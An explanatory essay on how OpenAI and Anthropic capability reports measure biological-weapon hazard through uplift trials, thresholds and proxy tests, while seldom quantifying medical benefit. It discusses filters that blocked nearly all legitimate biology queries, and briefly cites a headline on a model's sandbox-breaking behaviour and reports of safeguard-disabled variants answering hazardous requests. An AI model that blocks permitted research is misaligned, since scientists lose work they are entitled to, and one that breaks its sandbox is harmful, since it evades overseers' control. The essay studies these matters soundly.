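# Why frontier AI capability reports quantify biological hazard but not benefit

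## What a capability report is and how its biology section works

A capability report is any document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence model publishes what the model can do and how dangerous that is. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish one with each major model. One section covers the risk that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and it reports many numbers. The same knowledge of viruses, proteins and laboratory methods that creates this risk also makes a model useful to medicine, but developers seldom quantify that benefit in the section and almost never weigh it against the hazard. People disagree about whether this is a flaw or sound design, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how the hazard numbers are produced.

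### The documents and their readers

Capability reports start from a safety framework, the developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level in biology, for example, the company applies stricter protections.

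A system card is the capability report a developer publishes with a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has more than 190 pages, about a dozen of them on chemical and biological weapons. The developer's staff write the card and run most of the tests, with some outside help. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received OpenAI's new flagship model three weeks before the public did, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found that an early variant, with one layer of filters switched off, rarely refused one class of hazardous request, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all such requests.

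Risk reports, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in February, are wider in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months, covering the catastrophic risks of all its public models together. The August report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In-house experts draft each report. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it and decide what it means for release. The board then receives it, and at least 200 employees see an unredacted version.

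Most readers outside the company are specialists. METR (2026) reviewed the automated AI research part of Anthropic's first risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Biologists and journalists also read the cards. Stephen Turner, a biologist, writes about them in his newsletter.

### Dual-use and uplift

Suppose a student runs a polymerase chain reaction, the routine method for copying a stretch of DNA, and gets no copies. A good adviser would ask about the temperature settings, the age of the reagents and whether the control sample worked. This advice is much the same whatever DNA the student wants to copy and whatever the reason, so an AI model that can give it has a dual-use skill, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic adds that people with bad intentions know this and can make a dangerous task look like ordinary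 research.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The researcher Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and his colleagues, whom Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes, take the internet as the alternative: a model uplifts novices if they perform better with it than with "internet-only resources". To measure it for the failed reaction, one could give twenty students the internet and another twenty the internet plus the model. If eight of the first group and fourteen of the second get the reaction to work, then

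uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it = 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points.

This measures how much the model helps a student, not how well the model itself would do in an exam on DNA copying. A model could score well on the exam and still help little if the student already has a good manual, misreads the answer, or has clumsy hands.

The result also depends heavily on what "without the model" means. OpenAI's framework compares against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other models already make possible. If competitors already sell something just as good, a new model might offer large uplift over the tools of 2021 and still add almost no risk.

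### From a named threat to a safeguard

The biology section starts with a threat model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of its member companies' practice, says that developers and outside experts choose a broad danger, write scenarios of how it might come about and who might carry it out, and then design tests to fit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for ranking biology among the top risks. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and the materials and equipment for biological weapons work have become cheaper and easier to get, which makes know-how a larger share of the remaining barrier.

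The developer derives its thresholds from the scenarios, and two are now common. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with basic training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI calls this level High, and Anthropic's system cards label it CB-1. The second concerns help to expert teams seeking novel weapons. Anthropic's version, CB-2, is based on a group with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which today would also need one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that specialist in developing a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's counterpart, Critical, applies when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or when a model connected to laboratory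 equipment can make a regulated or novel agent from start to finish with no human involved.

The wording of the thresholds varies by company. According to METR, Microsoft has four levels, one of which includes both some help to experts and some help to people with moderate skill. All these thresholds describe only danger, and whether they should also include benefit is a separate question.

Developers cannot test a model's biological hazard directly, so they use proxies. The cheapest is a written exam that tests knowledge of a field such as virology, with some questions based on images. Protocol troubleshooting tests whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. In red-teaming, experts try to get something dangerous out of the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to question a version without safeguards, using only brief and open-ended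 prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model did poorly at combining known concepts into new threats.

Uplift trials cost the most and come closest to testing whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet and some also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a rubric, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. But a plan is far short of a weapon, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies. Its one small trial in a real laboratory, with eight people and basic protocols, found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the result is weak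 evidence about the model, though it may be some evidence of how hard basic laboratory work is for beginners.

Developers may run only the automated tests if a new model looks weaker than one they have already examined. Anthropic did this for Opus 5, without red-teaming by biologists or an uplift trial.

A raw score means little until the developer compares it with something, such as human performance. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions, while the experts who supplied the baseline averaged 0.221. On a task of predicting and designing the behaviour of RNA sequences, the model's average score beat three quarters of a comparison group of 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. Other tests compare the model with another program or a fixed mark, or have no standard yet. For example, OpenAI has tried out a simulated laboratory exercise with three harmless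 organisms but, according to Turner's excerpts, has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

Developers intend these scores as upper estimates of what a model can do. Anthropic tests several versions of a model, including one trained without safeguards, and reports the highest result on each test. OpenAI does something similar with refusals, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives an example from GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of OpenAI's flagship for approved life-science organisations. The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge, just under the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may be hiding what the model knows, which raised the score to 85.0%. Erring on the high side is sensible for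 a developer trying to rule out a danger, but the published figure doesn't estimate what an ordinary user would get.

The developer then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6 was over the mark on three of four tests after the adjustment, and OpenAI kept it at High. This decision can involve a lot of judgement, as the Opus 5 card shows. The model passed the marks on both tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic regards those tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient", and concluded that the model does not cross the threshold. It relied on a comparison with Mythos 5, a stronger model of its own. In a side experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design thirty proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all thirty. One Opus 5 run delivered seventeen, unranked, after dropping part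 of the goal, and the other delivered none. Three runs are weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done the experiment at scale. The task is also entirely benign, and a drug company might want it done, so Anthropic was treating a failure at useful biology as evidence that the model was less dangerous.

The biology section ends with the safeguards. For models it treats as having reached CB-1, Anthropic uses automatic filters that check questions and answers in real time, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, Anthropic commits in its framework to protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and even during development for models that reach Critical.

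The safeguard cost is the legitimate work lost because filters, refusals or access rules block it. Anthropic launched one model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, presumably including the student's question about DNA copying. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes one way to measure this cost, using 542 prompts in three tiers: topics that SecureBio would restrict for nearly everyone, risky topics it would open to verified researchers, and ordinary biology that should be open to all, where refusals are the clearest examples of safeguard cost.

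### What "benefit" can mean

People who complain that capability reports leave out benefit may mean different things, and whether they are right can depend on which one they mean.

The easiest result to publish is a benign capability score, which measures a model's performance on a test of legitimate research tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section titled "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". Infobae reports that the model scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version, and 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0%. Such scores also appear in advertising. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model scored nine percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of scientific computing. These scores show that a model can do a task, but not that it has benefited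 anyone. Tests of benign capability can also overlap with hazard tests. Anthropic's card and OpenAI's addendum both list among their biological risk evaluations a task of predicting whether the shell of a harmless virus will assemble properly, and gene therapy uses that same virus to deliver its payload.

Realised benefit is the good that follows from using a model, such as experiments that finish sooner or treatments that reach patients, compared with what would have happened without it. Measuring it requires the same kind of comparison group as measuring uplift. If the student with the model gets the reaction to work on Tuesday and would otherwise have managed it on Friday, the realised benefit so far is three days saved. Whether those three days ever matter to a patient depends on the rest of the project, trials, regulators and money, which benchmark scores don't measure.

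Benefit can also enter a decision through a risk-benefit determination, which is a stated judgement about whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Under Anthropic's framework, the company must explain in every risk report whether, and if so why, it believes that the benefits justify the risks it has identified. The explanation need not include a number, and the benefits need not be medical. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic devoted the chapter before its determination to the benefits of its own operation as a frontier AI company.

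## What the reports of 2025 and 2026 count

Scores for benign capabilities, the weakest evidence of benefit, are now easy to find in capability reports. OpenAI gives them a separate section in the cards for its life-science models, and Anthropic puts gains in scientific reasoning at the top of its system cards. Anthropic also states in its risk reports that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". By late 2026, the criticism that developers quantify biological hazard but leave out benefit was only partly true of these two companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may report hazard and benefit differently.

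### The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card

OpenAI makes the GPT-Rosalind models for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, has one part on beneficial capability and another on severe harm. OpenAI made the model by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, on life-science data. It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which it had not done with GPT-5.5, and relies mainly on vetting the organisations that use the model as a safeguard.

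The part on benefit comes first and has four tests. In the medicinal chemistry test, the model has to read chemical structures, predict how potent and toxic a drug will be and how the body will absorb and clear it, decide which candidates to improve, and plan how to make them. In the genomics test, the model gets realistic data and has to produce a complete analysis, with quality checks and corrections, that ends in an answer a scientist could act on. LifeSciBench uses tasks from practising researchers, and outside experts judge the answers. Labwork Bench tests whether the model can predict how a change to a real laboratory protocol will affect the result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on this test, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

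OpenAI writes that it designed LifeSciBench to measure "real world impact". That phrase overstates what the benchmark measures, because experts judge each answer before anyone has used it.

Three of the six tests in the part on severe harm are about troubleshooting. The first uses 108 multiple-choice questions about common published protocols, each with a gross error in the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options to make them harder. The second uses virology questions from SecureBio that can have several right answers, and the third is OpenAI's own TroubleshootingBench. A knowledge test that OpenAI built with the firm Gryphon Scientific covers practical details that people outside the field would struggle to find.

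The last two hazard tests look a lot like drug discovery. In one, the model gets five candidate proteins, all rated highly by a standard prediction program, and must pick the only one that binds to a target. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI proposes 50% as the level for concern. In the other, the model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to one of eleven proteins that control genes. OpenAI would regard the ability as significant if the model beat a free program 80% of the time, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short. The company's descriptions of the four benefit tests give no such threshold for when the model would be useful enough to justify a given risk.

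OpenAI opens the benefit part by explaining how to read the two sets of scores. The benefit tests measure how well the model does the research tasks it was designed for. The hazard tests measure "related but distinct" capabilities. OpenAI compares the hazard results with its severe-harm thresholds when it decides on safeguards and release, and does not treat them "as the primary measure of product benefit". It is sensible to warn readers against taking a high hazard score as evidence of a better product, but OpenAI's explanation gives only the hazard scores a role in the release decision.

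Laboratory troubleshooting appears under both headings. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They then wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols, 156 in all. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, such as poor mixing, and describes the failed result. The model has to find the mistake and correct it. Labwork Bench also uses unpublished data from real protocols, and OpenAI says the benchmark's purposes range from troubleshooting to optimisation.

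Labwork Bench tests whether a model can predict the result of a change, while TroubleshootingBench tests whether it can identify the cause of a bad result. A scientist might do both in an afternoon. The student's failed DNA-copying reaction could appear in either test, and OpenAI uses the same sentence to introduce both sets of results, stating that a higher score indicates higher capability.

The two tests may still measure different things. TroubleshootingBench draws partly on virology, whereas OpenAI doesn't specify the fields behind Labwork Bench, and a model might improve on one without improving on the other. But the card has some evidence that the skills improve together. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for beneficial work, and not specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, yet the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every hazard test except SecureBio's virology questions,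 five of the six in all. Some of the gains may be very small, so the evidence that the training did not lower the hazard scores is stronger than the evidence that it raised them much.

OpenAI treated the model as High but below Critical, and its Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards because it found that they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The card does not state that the benefits justify any remaining risk. OpenAI considers benefit separately, when an organisation applies for access. The applicant must show that it does legitimate research with public benefit, has good governance and can keep the model secure. For these customers, OpenAI omits the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available flagships. It appears to be accepting weaker controls on each answer in return for a more useful model and a smaller, better-known group of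 users, but it quantifies neither the risk nor the benefit of this trade.

### Science and weapons in the Claude cards

Anthropic has no separate line of biology models, and its cards cover everything from coding to the model's welfare. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with the model's gains, including those in mathematical and scientific reasoning, and covers biological weapons later, under the Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, has the same order. The cards therefore omit benefit only in part, since they report scientific ability as a general capability, apart from the weapons tests.

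The biological safeguards, however, follow from the weapons results. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

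The newest Claude card, from November, covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards. Its biology section has numbers that would fit in a report on benefit. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not possibly have finished within 16 hours without the model.

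If a working day has eight hours, and the teams used the full 16, the graders' estimate implies

time saved = (15 × 8) − 16 = 104 hours,

or work done about seven and a half times as fast. The calculation is fragile, because the 15 days are a judgement by graders and no control group did the task unaided. The work was also of mixed quality. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best report overall, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Reproducing a plan that probably wouldn't work is an odd thing to spend 15 days on. Still, a hospital laboratory that wanted to know whether the model was worth buying would ask for much the same estimate, and Anthropic uses it as evidence of hazard.

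Anthropic concluded from the exercise that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at identifying which ideas are new and which technical details matter. It kept the model below CB-2. thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed it. The objection is relevant to benefit too, because if the hazard figures only inform a judgement by the company's staff, a benefit figure could in principle do the same.

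Anthropic also uses everyday helpfulness as evidence of hazard in its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the August edition assesses biological capability partly by how much the models help with typical real-world biology tasks. The edition cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times, which a product page would present as a benefit. thezvi finds the figure fairly reassuring, reasoning that AI will speed up nearly all mental work, and worries more about people becoming able to do things they previously could not.

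Anthropic makes its plainest claims of benefit in the launch announcement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements in software, electronics, robotics, mathematics and the physics of black holes. The same introduction treats biology as a matter of access, stating that Fable has strong biology safeguards and that organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

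### Counting the work that safeguards block

Anthropic publishes some numbers on how much its safeguards block, which is an indirect measure of benefit. Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research tasks, and the older Opus 5 answers them instead. In early testing, the filters blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's did (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If it is right, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were probably harmless.

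Without a total, however, the percentage doesn't show how much research this restored. A fall from 10,000 blocks to 6,000 and a fall from 100 to 60 are both 40%. The loss from each block also depends on how much worse Opus 5 is at the task. A scientist might not notice the difference on a simple question about a buffer solution, but it could be the whole reason for wanting the newer model for a long analysis of protein data.

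The system cards also report how often a model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic reported very low rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and later described Opus 5's as among the lowest of any recent model. But these rates come from prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias, and they seem to describe the model's own replies, whereas separate filters block biology queries. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, so its refusal rate would have badly misled a biologist.

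### Anthropic's case that the benefits justify the risks

As its framework requires, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits for the company as a whole, in its risk reports. The February *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about four of its roughly one hundred pages to benefits, which the company considers when deciding whether to continue developing and deploying AI.

Most of those pages concern Anthropic's own activities and aims. The company hopes that staying at the frontier will let it put extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, including life sciences, education and healthcare. It also hopes to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and to inform governments and the public about what AI can do. Its thirteen examples of what it has done so far include discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations, research on alignment, and advice to policymakers on export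 controls. Anthropic also lists its years of writing about dangerous capabilities in system cards as a benefit.

Two of the thirteen examples mention the life sciences. Anthropic has begun major partnerships in the field and has built packaged instructions for genomics analysis and connectors that link Claude to scientific literature. Over 10,000 scientists had used the connectors in the previous 28 days.

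This is the only count of users in the benefits section. It is better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because it counts people who chose to use the tools for their work. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it defines a scientist or what these people achieved. A doctoral student who looked up a single paper presumably counts as much as a laboratory that found a new drug target. Many of the 10,000 could have found the same papers with an ordinary search engine, perhaps a little more slowly, and the count doesn't distinguish them from those who couldn't.

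Anthropic also counts benefits more narrowly than it counts risks. For each risk, it assesses both the marginal risk that its own systems add and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. For benefits, it concentrates on what Anthropic contributes beyond the industry as a whole. If a laboratory found a treatment a year early with Claude but could have done so just as well with a competitor's model, that year would not count as a benefit. If the same two models gave equal help to an attacker, that help would not count towards the marginal risk but would still count towards the absolute risk. The narrow focus on benefits makes sense because the section is about whether Anthropic should stay at the frontier, but it means that even a perfect count would leave out most of what AI does for medicine.

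In its brief determination, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its development and deployment so far pass the cost-benefit test because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It showed no calculation, and at this step it described both the risks and the benefits only in words. In the body of the report, the sentence announcing the result starts with "while" and has no main clause, so a caveat may be missing.

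This brevity is defensible if the risks are very low, because even a rough and modest estimate of benefit would then outweigh them, and precision would add little. Anthropic more or less takes this view, writing that the section might become "more load-bearing" and go into more detail if the risks rose.

By August, according to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. By thezvi's account, it also raised its rating for risks from automated AI research from very low in February to low, with less confidence than before. It summed up biological risk as low but not negligible.

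Section 5.3 of the August report again covers benefits. thezvi summarises it in eleven points, nearly all about Anthropic's conduct. They include its delayed and restricted release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its work on the character and welfare of its models. Medicine and biology would fit only under the last point, work on beneficial deployments. thezvi gives only headings, so the section itself may contain usage figures. Judging by the headings, though, Anthropic relied even more in August than in February on the argument that it is a responsible company.

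A news item on Webull in August reported that Anthropic's models still passed the test, with the benefits of current deployment outweighing the risks the company had identified. thezvi sees some merit in several of the claims but doubts that the section belongs in a risk report, and points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own existence is worthwhile. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic gives rough probabilities for several steps toward a novel weapon, so it is willing to publish uncertain numbers about hazard.

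A determination for the whole company also can't settle the narrower question about biology. Anthropic could pass its test overall even if one model's biology skills did more harm than good, or if its biology filters blocked research worth far more than the safety they added. Detecting either problem would require a separate comparison of benefits and risks for biology. The system cards don't make one and, from what thezvi describes, neither do the risk reports.

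### Where the numbers stand and which kind is absent

The table compares six of the two companies' reports, all from 2026.

| Report | Biology as hazard | Biology or science as ability or benefit | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card | Six tests, in the later part on severe harm | Four tests, in the earlier part on beneficial capability | High but not Critical, with sufficient safeguards |
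| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum | Four tests with marks for High capability | Scores in a section on beneficial capability | Kept at High |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 card | Weapons evaluations, under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Scientific reasoning, among general gains at the start | CB-1 but not CB-2, with expanded safeguards |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card, quoted by thezvi | Team exercise, including working time saved | General science, in the separate launch announcement | Below CB-2 |
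| Anthropic, February risk report | Two chapters on weapons, with verbal ratings | Late section on benefits, with one count of users | Cost-benefit test for the whole company, in words |
| Anthropic, August risk report, summarised by thezvi | Weapons chapter, with rough probabilities | Section 5.3, mostly on company conduct | The same test, again passed |

OpenAI's cards for its life-science models report scores for benign capabilities, and Anthropic makes broader claims about scientific ability. Anthropic also makes a risk-benefit determination, but only for the company as a whole and without a calculation. The reports do not count realised benefit, the good that follows from using a model.

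Timing may be part of the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card when they release a model, before most users have done anything with it. A developer can test for hazard in advance but has to wait for realised benefit. This only partly justifies leaving out benefit, since a card could report what scientists had done with the previous model. OpenAI is well placed to do this for GPT-Rosalind, because it reviews each organisation's intended use before granting access and so knows what every project is supposed to achieve. Timing is an even weaker justification in Anthropic's risk reports, which cover models that people have been using for some time.

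## The case for keeping benefit out of safety reports

Even if a developer had a sound figure for realised benefit on the day of release, there would be a case for keeping it out of the safety report. Anthropic based its 2025 policy largely on that case and abandoned part of it in 2026, so its documents contain both the reasoning and some reasons to doubt it.

### What a threshold is for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (effective May 2025) defines a capability threshold by how much more dangerous a model would be under its existing safeguards. The model's usefulness is not part of the definition. Suppose a developer has two models that would help an attacker equally, but only one is good at finding drug targets. Both need the same protection, because a model's usefulness doesn't make the attacker less dangerous. The useful one may still justify more precise filters,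 or a quicker way for hospital laboratories to get an exemption.

Ordinary safety rules work similarly. The number of fire exits a cinema needs depends on how many people it seats, not on how good its films are. Adding a page about the films to the inspection report would not help the owner make the exits safer, and it might lead readers to think that good films make up for unsafe ones.

A narrow question is also easier to act on. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version of the policy, described in a personal post how the biological threshold affected work inside the company. To make its models hard to trick into dangerous answers, Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems, keep them cheap to run and up to date, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide on exemptions, and get partners that offer Claude on other platforms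 to run the same filters. This work fell to busy people with different managers and different opinions about what is dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very like the policy. If each team had been free to reply that the benefits outweighed the risks, the filters might well have come later or worked less well.

But Karnofsky also writes that he is "pretty uncertain" whether this robustness was worth all the effort it took. A threshold can prompt a company to act, but it doesn't help anyone judge afterwards whether the work was worthwhile. To judge that, Anthropic would need some idea of what the filters prevented and what legitimate research they blocked.

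The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also concentrates on risk. Its 2026 edition covers emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves AI's broader effects to other assessments. The experts justify this focus partly by their mandate, since the report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They also treat managing the risks as necessary for enjoying the benefits.

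This division of labour makes sense for a panel that releases no models and makes no policy recommendations. Governments can read its report alongside other evidence and weigh the risks and benefits themselves. But the company that writes a system card also decides whether to release the model. If it leaves benefit out, readers may have no other way to learn why it went ahead.

### People who never agreed to the risk

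A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient who hopes to benefit from it, and the patient can refuse it. If somebody used an AI model to start a pandemic, most of the victims would have had no say in the model's release, and many would never have used it. On this view, a developer has no right to weigh its users' gains against those victims' lives, just as a factory has no right to poison its neighbours' well to save its customers money.

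The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. If a filter blocks too much research, the developer can loosen it next week, and many of the affected projects will be only a week or two behind. But the developer can't undo the release of a virus that is already spreading. And because biological attacks are rare, several years without one, even with many satisfied users, are weak evidence that the risk was small.

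In version 2.2, Anthropic gave a related reason for its threshold on known weapons. A model that could significantly help people with basic training might greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities", such as those of doctors and public health agencies.

This argument is strongest when the benefit is convenience or profit, and much weaker when other people's lives also depend on the benefit. A patient waiting for a treatment has no more say over a developer's filters than a pandemic victim has over its releases, and dying before the treatment arrives is also irreversible. The scale still differs, since one pandemic could kill millions of people within months, while delaying a treatment usually does harm more slowly, and another laboratory may deliver the treatment anyway. A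 developer could reasonably give the pandemic far more weight for this reason, but that would still mean weighing it against the benefit.

A developer can also refuse to trade lives for benefits and still report the benefits. It could publish an estimate of the good its model does while stating that no amount of benefit would excuse weak safeguards. OpenAI comes close to this in its GPT-Rosalind cards, where it reports scores for beneficial capability but uses the hazard scores to decide on safeguards.

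### Who would write the benefit section

Developers already have many places to describe the good their models do. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, a product page, quotes one customer on the "transformative promise of AI to life sciences" and another on getting to "patient impact" faster. Readers know that a product page is meant to sell. If the company made the same claims in a safety report, its commercial interest would be just as strong, but readers would be less likely to take it into account.

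A developer that wants to release a model has reason to understate its hazard and overstate its benefit. If the report covers only hazard, a sceptical reader has to correct for only one of these biases. This is perhaps the best practical argument for leaving benefit out, because it holds even if weighing hazard against benefit is right in principle.

Overstatement needn't involve a false number. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Claude analysed laboratory measurements of a chemical sample and finished its report within 25 minutes. A chemist needs roughly 30 minutes to an hour for the same analysis by hand. The laboratory's own finished report, however, had arrived four days after the first measurement. Depending on the comparison,

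speed-up over the chemist's working time = 30 to 60 minutes ÷ 25 minutes = 1.2 to 2.4 times

speed-up over the wait for the report = 5,760 minutes ÷ 25 minutes = about 230 times.

Both are correct, but the four days presumably include a lot of time when nobody was working on the sample. A marketing department would readily choose the more flattering one.

A developer can also report its models' benefits candidly. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes asking its models to design proteins that would bind to 15 targets. Two of the models had overall success rates above 20%, and Anthropic adds that rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%. One target was GDF-8, which limits muscle growth. The Next Web describes the protein work as dual-use, and in its Opus 5 card, Anthropic treated a similar task as evidence about novel weapons.

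### The enzyme dispute

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish what good a model has done. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its new biology laboratory had used Claude to find an unusual system in bacteriophages. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a repeating DNA pattern beside the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles one in CRISPR, the microbial system that scientists adapted into common gene-editing tools.

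According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 such enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most promising. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the "Claude-led discovery" might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after.

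Nobody has yet shown what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release. Anthropic claimed only to have recognised the repeating pattern and what it might mean, and acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports. No peer-reviewed journal had published the research.

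Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had shared key parts of their unpublished findings with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said the group had found the repeats and an associated protein more than a year before Anthropic presented them as Claude's key contribution. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on the material the group had shared.

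Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic holds the training data and did not publish the exact prompts it gave the agents. A leading mathematician had recently raised a similar worry about OpenAI, after using its models to work on a problem that the company then claimed to have solved.

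It isn't obvious what Anthropic should write about this in a benefit section. If Claude found the system independently, the world learned about it somewhat earlier than it would have from Copenhagen, and the value of that depends on whether the system turns out to be useful. If Claude drew on Mestre's work, the benefit might be close to zero, or negative if other scientists became afraid to use Claude for unpublished research. Claude presumably also saved Mestre's group some time on code and manuscripts, a benefit that Anthropic's announcement didn't include.

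Part of the difficulty is deciding how much credit for a discovery belongs to the AI. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, from the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, points out that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, whereas some people see scientific knowledge as the product of collaboration and a growing set of tools. Anthropic has a financial interest in presenting its systems as discoverers. It expects to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, according to The Irish Times, and has made biological research a central part of its mission.

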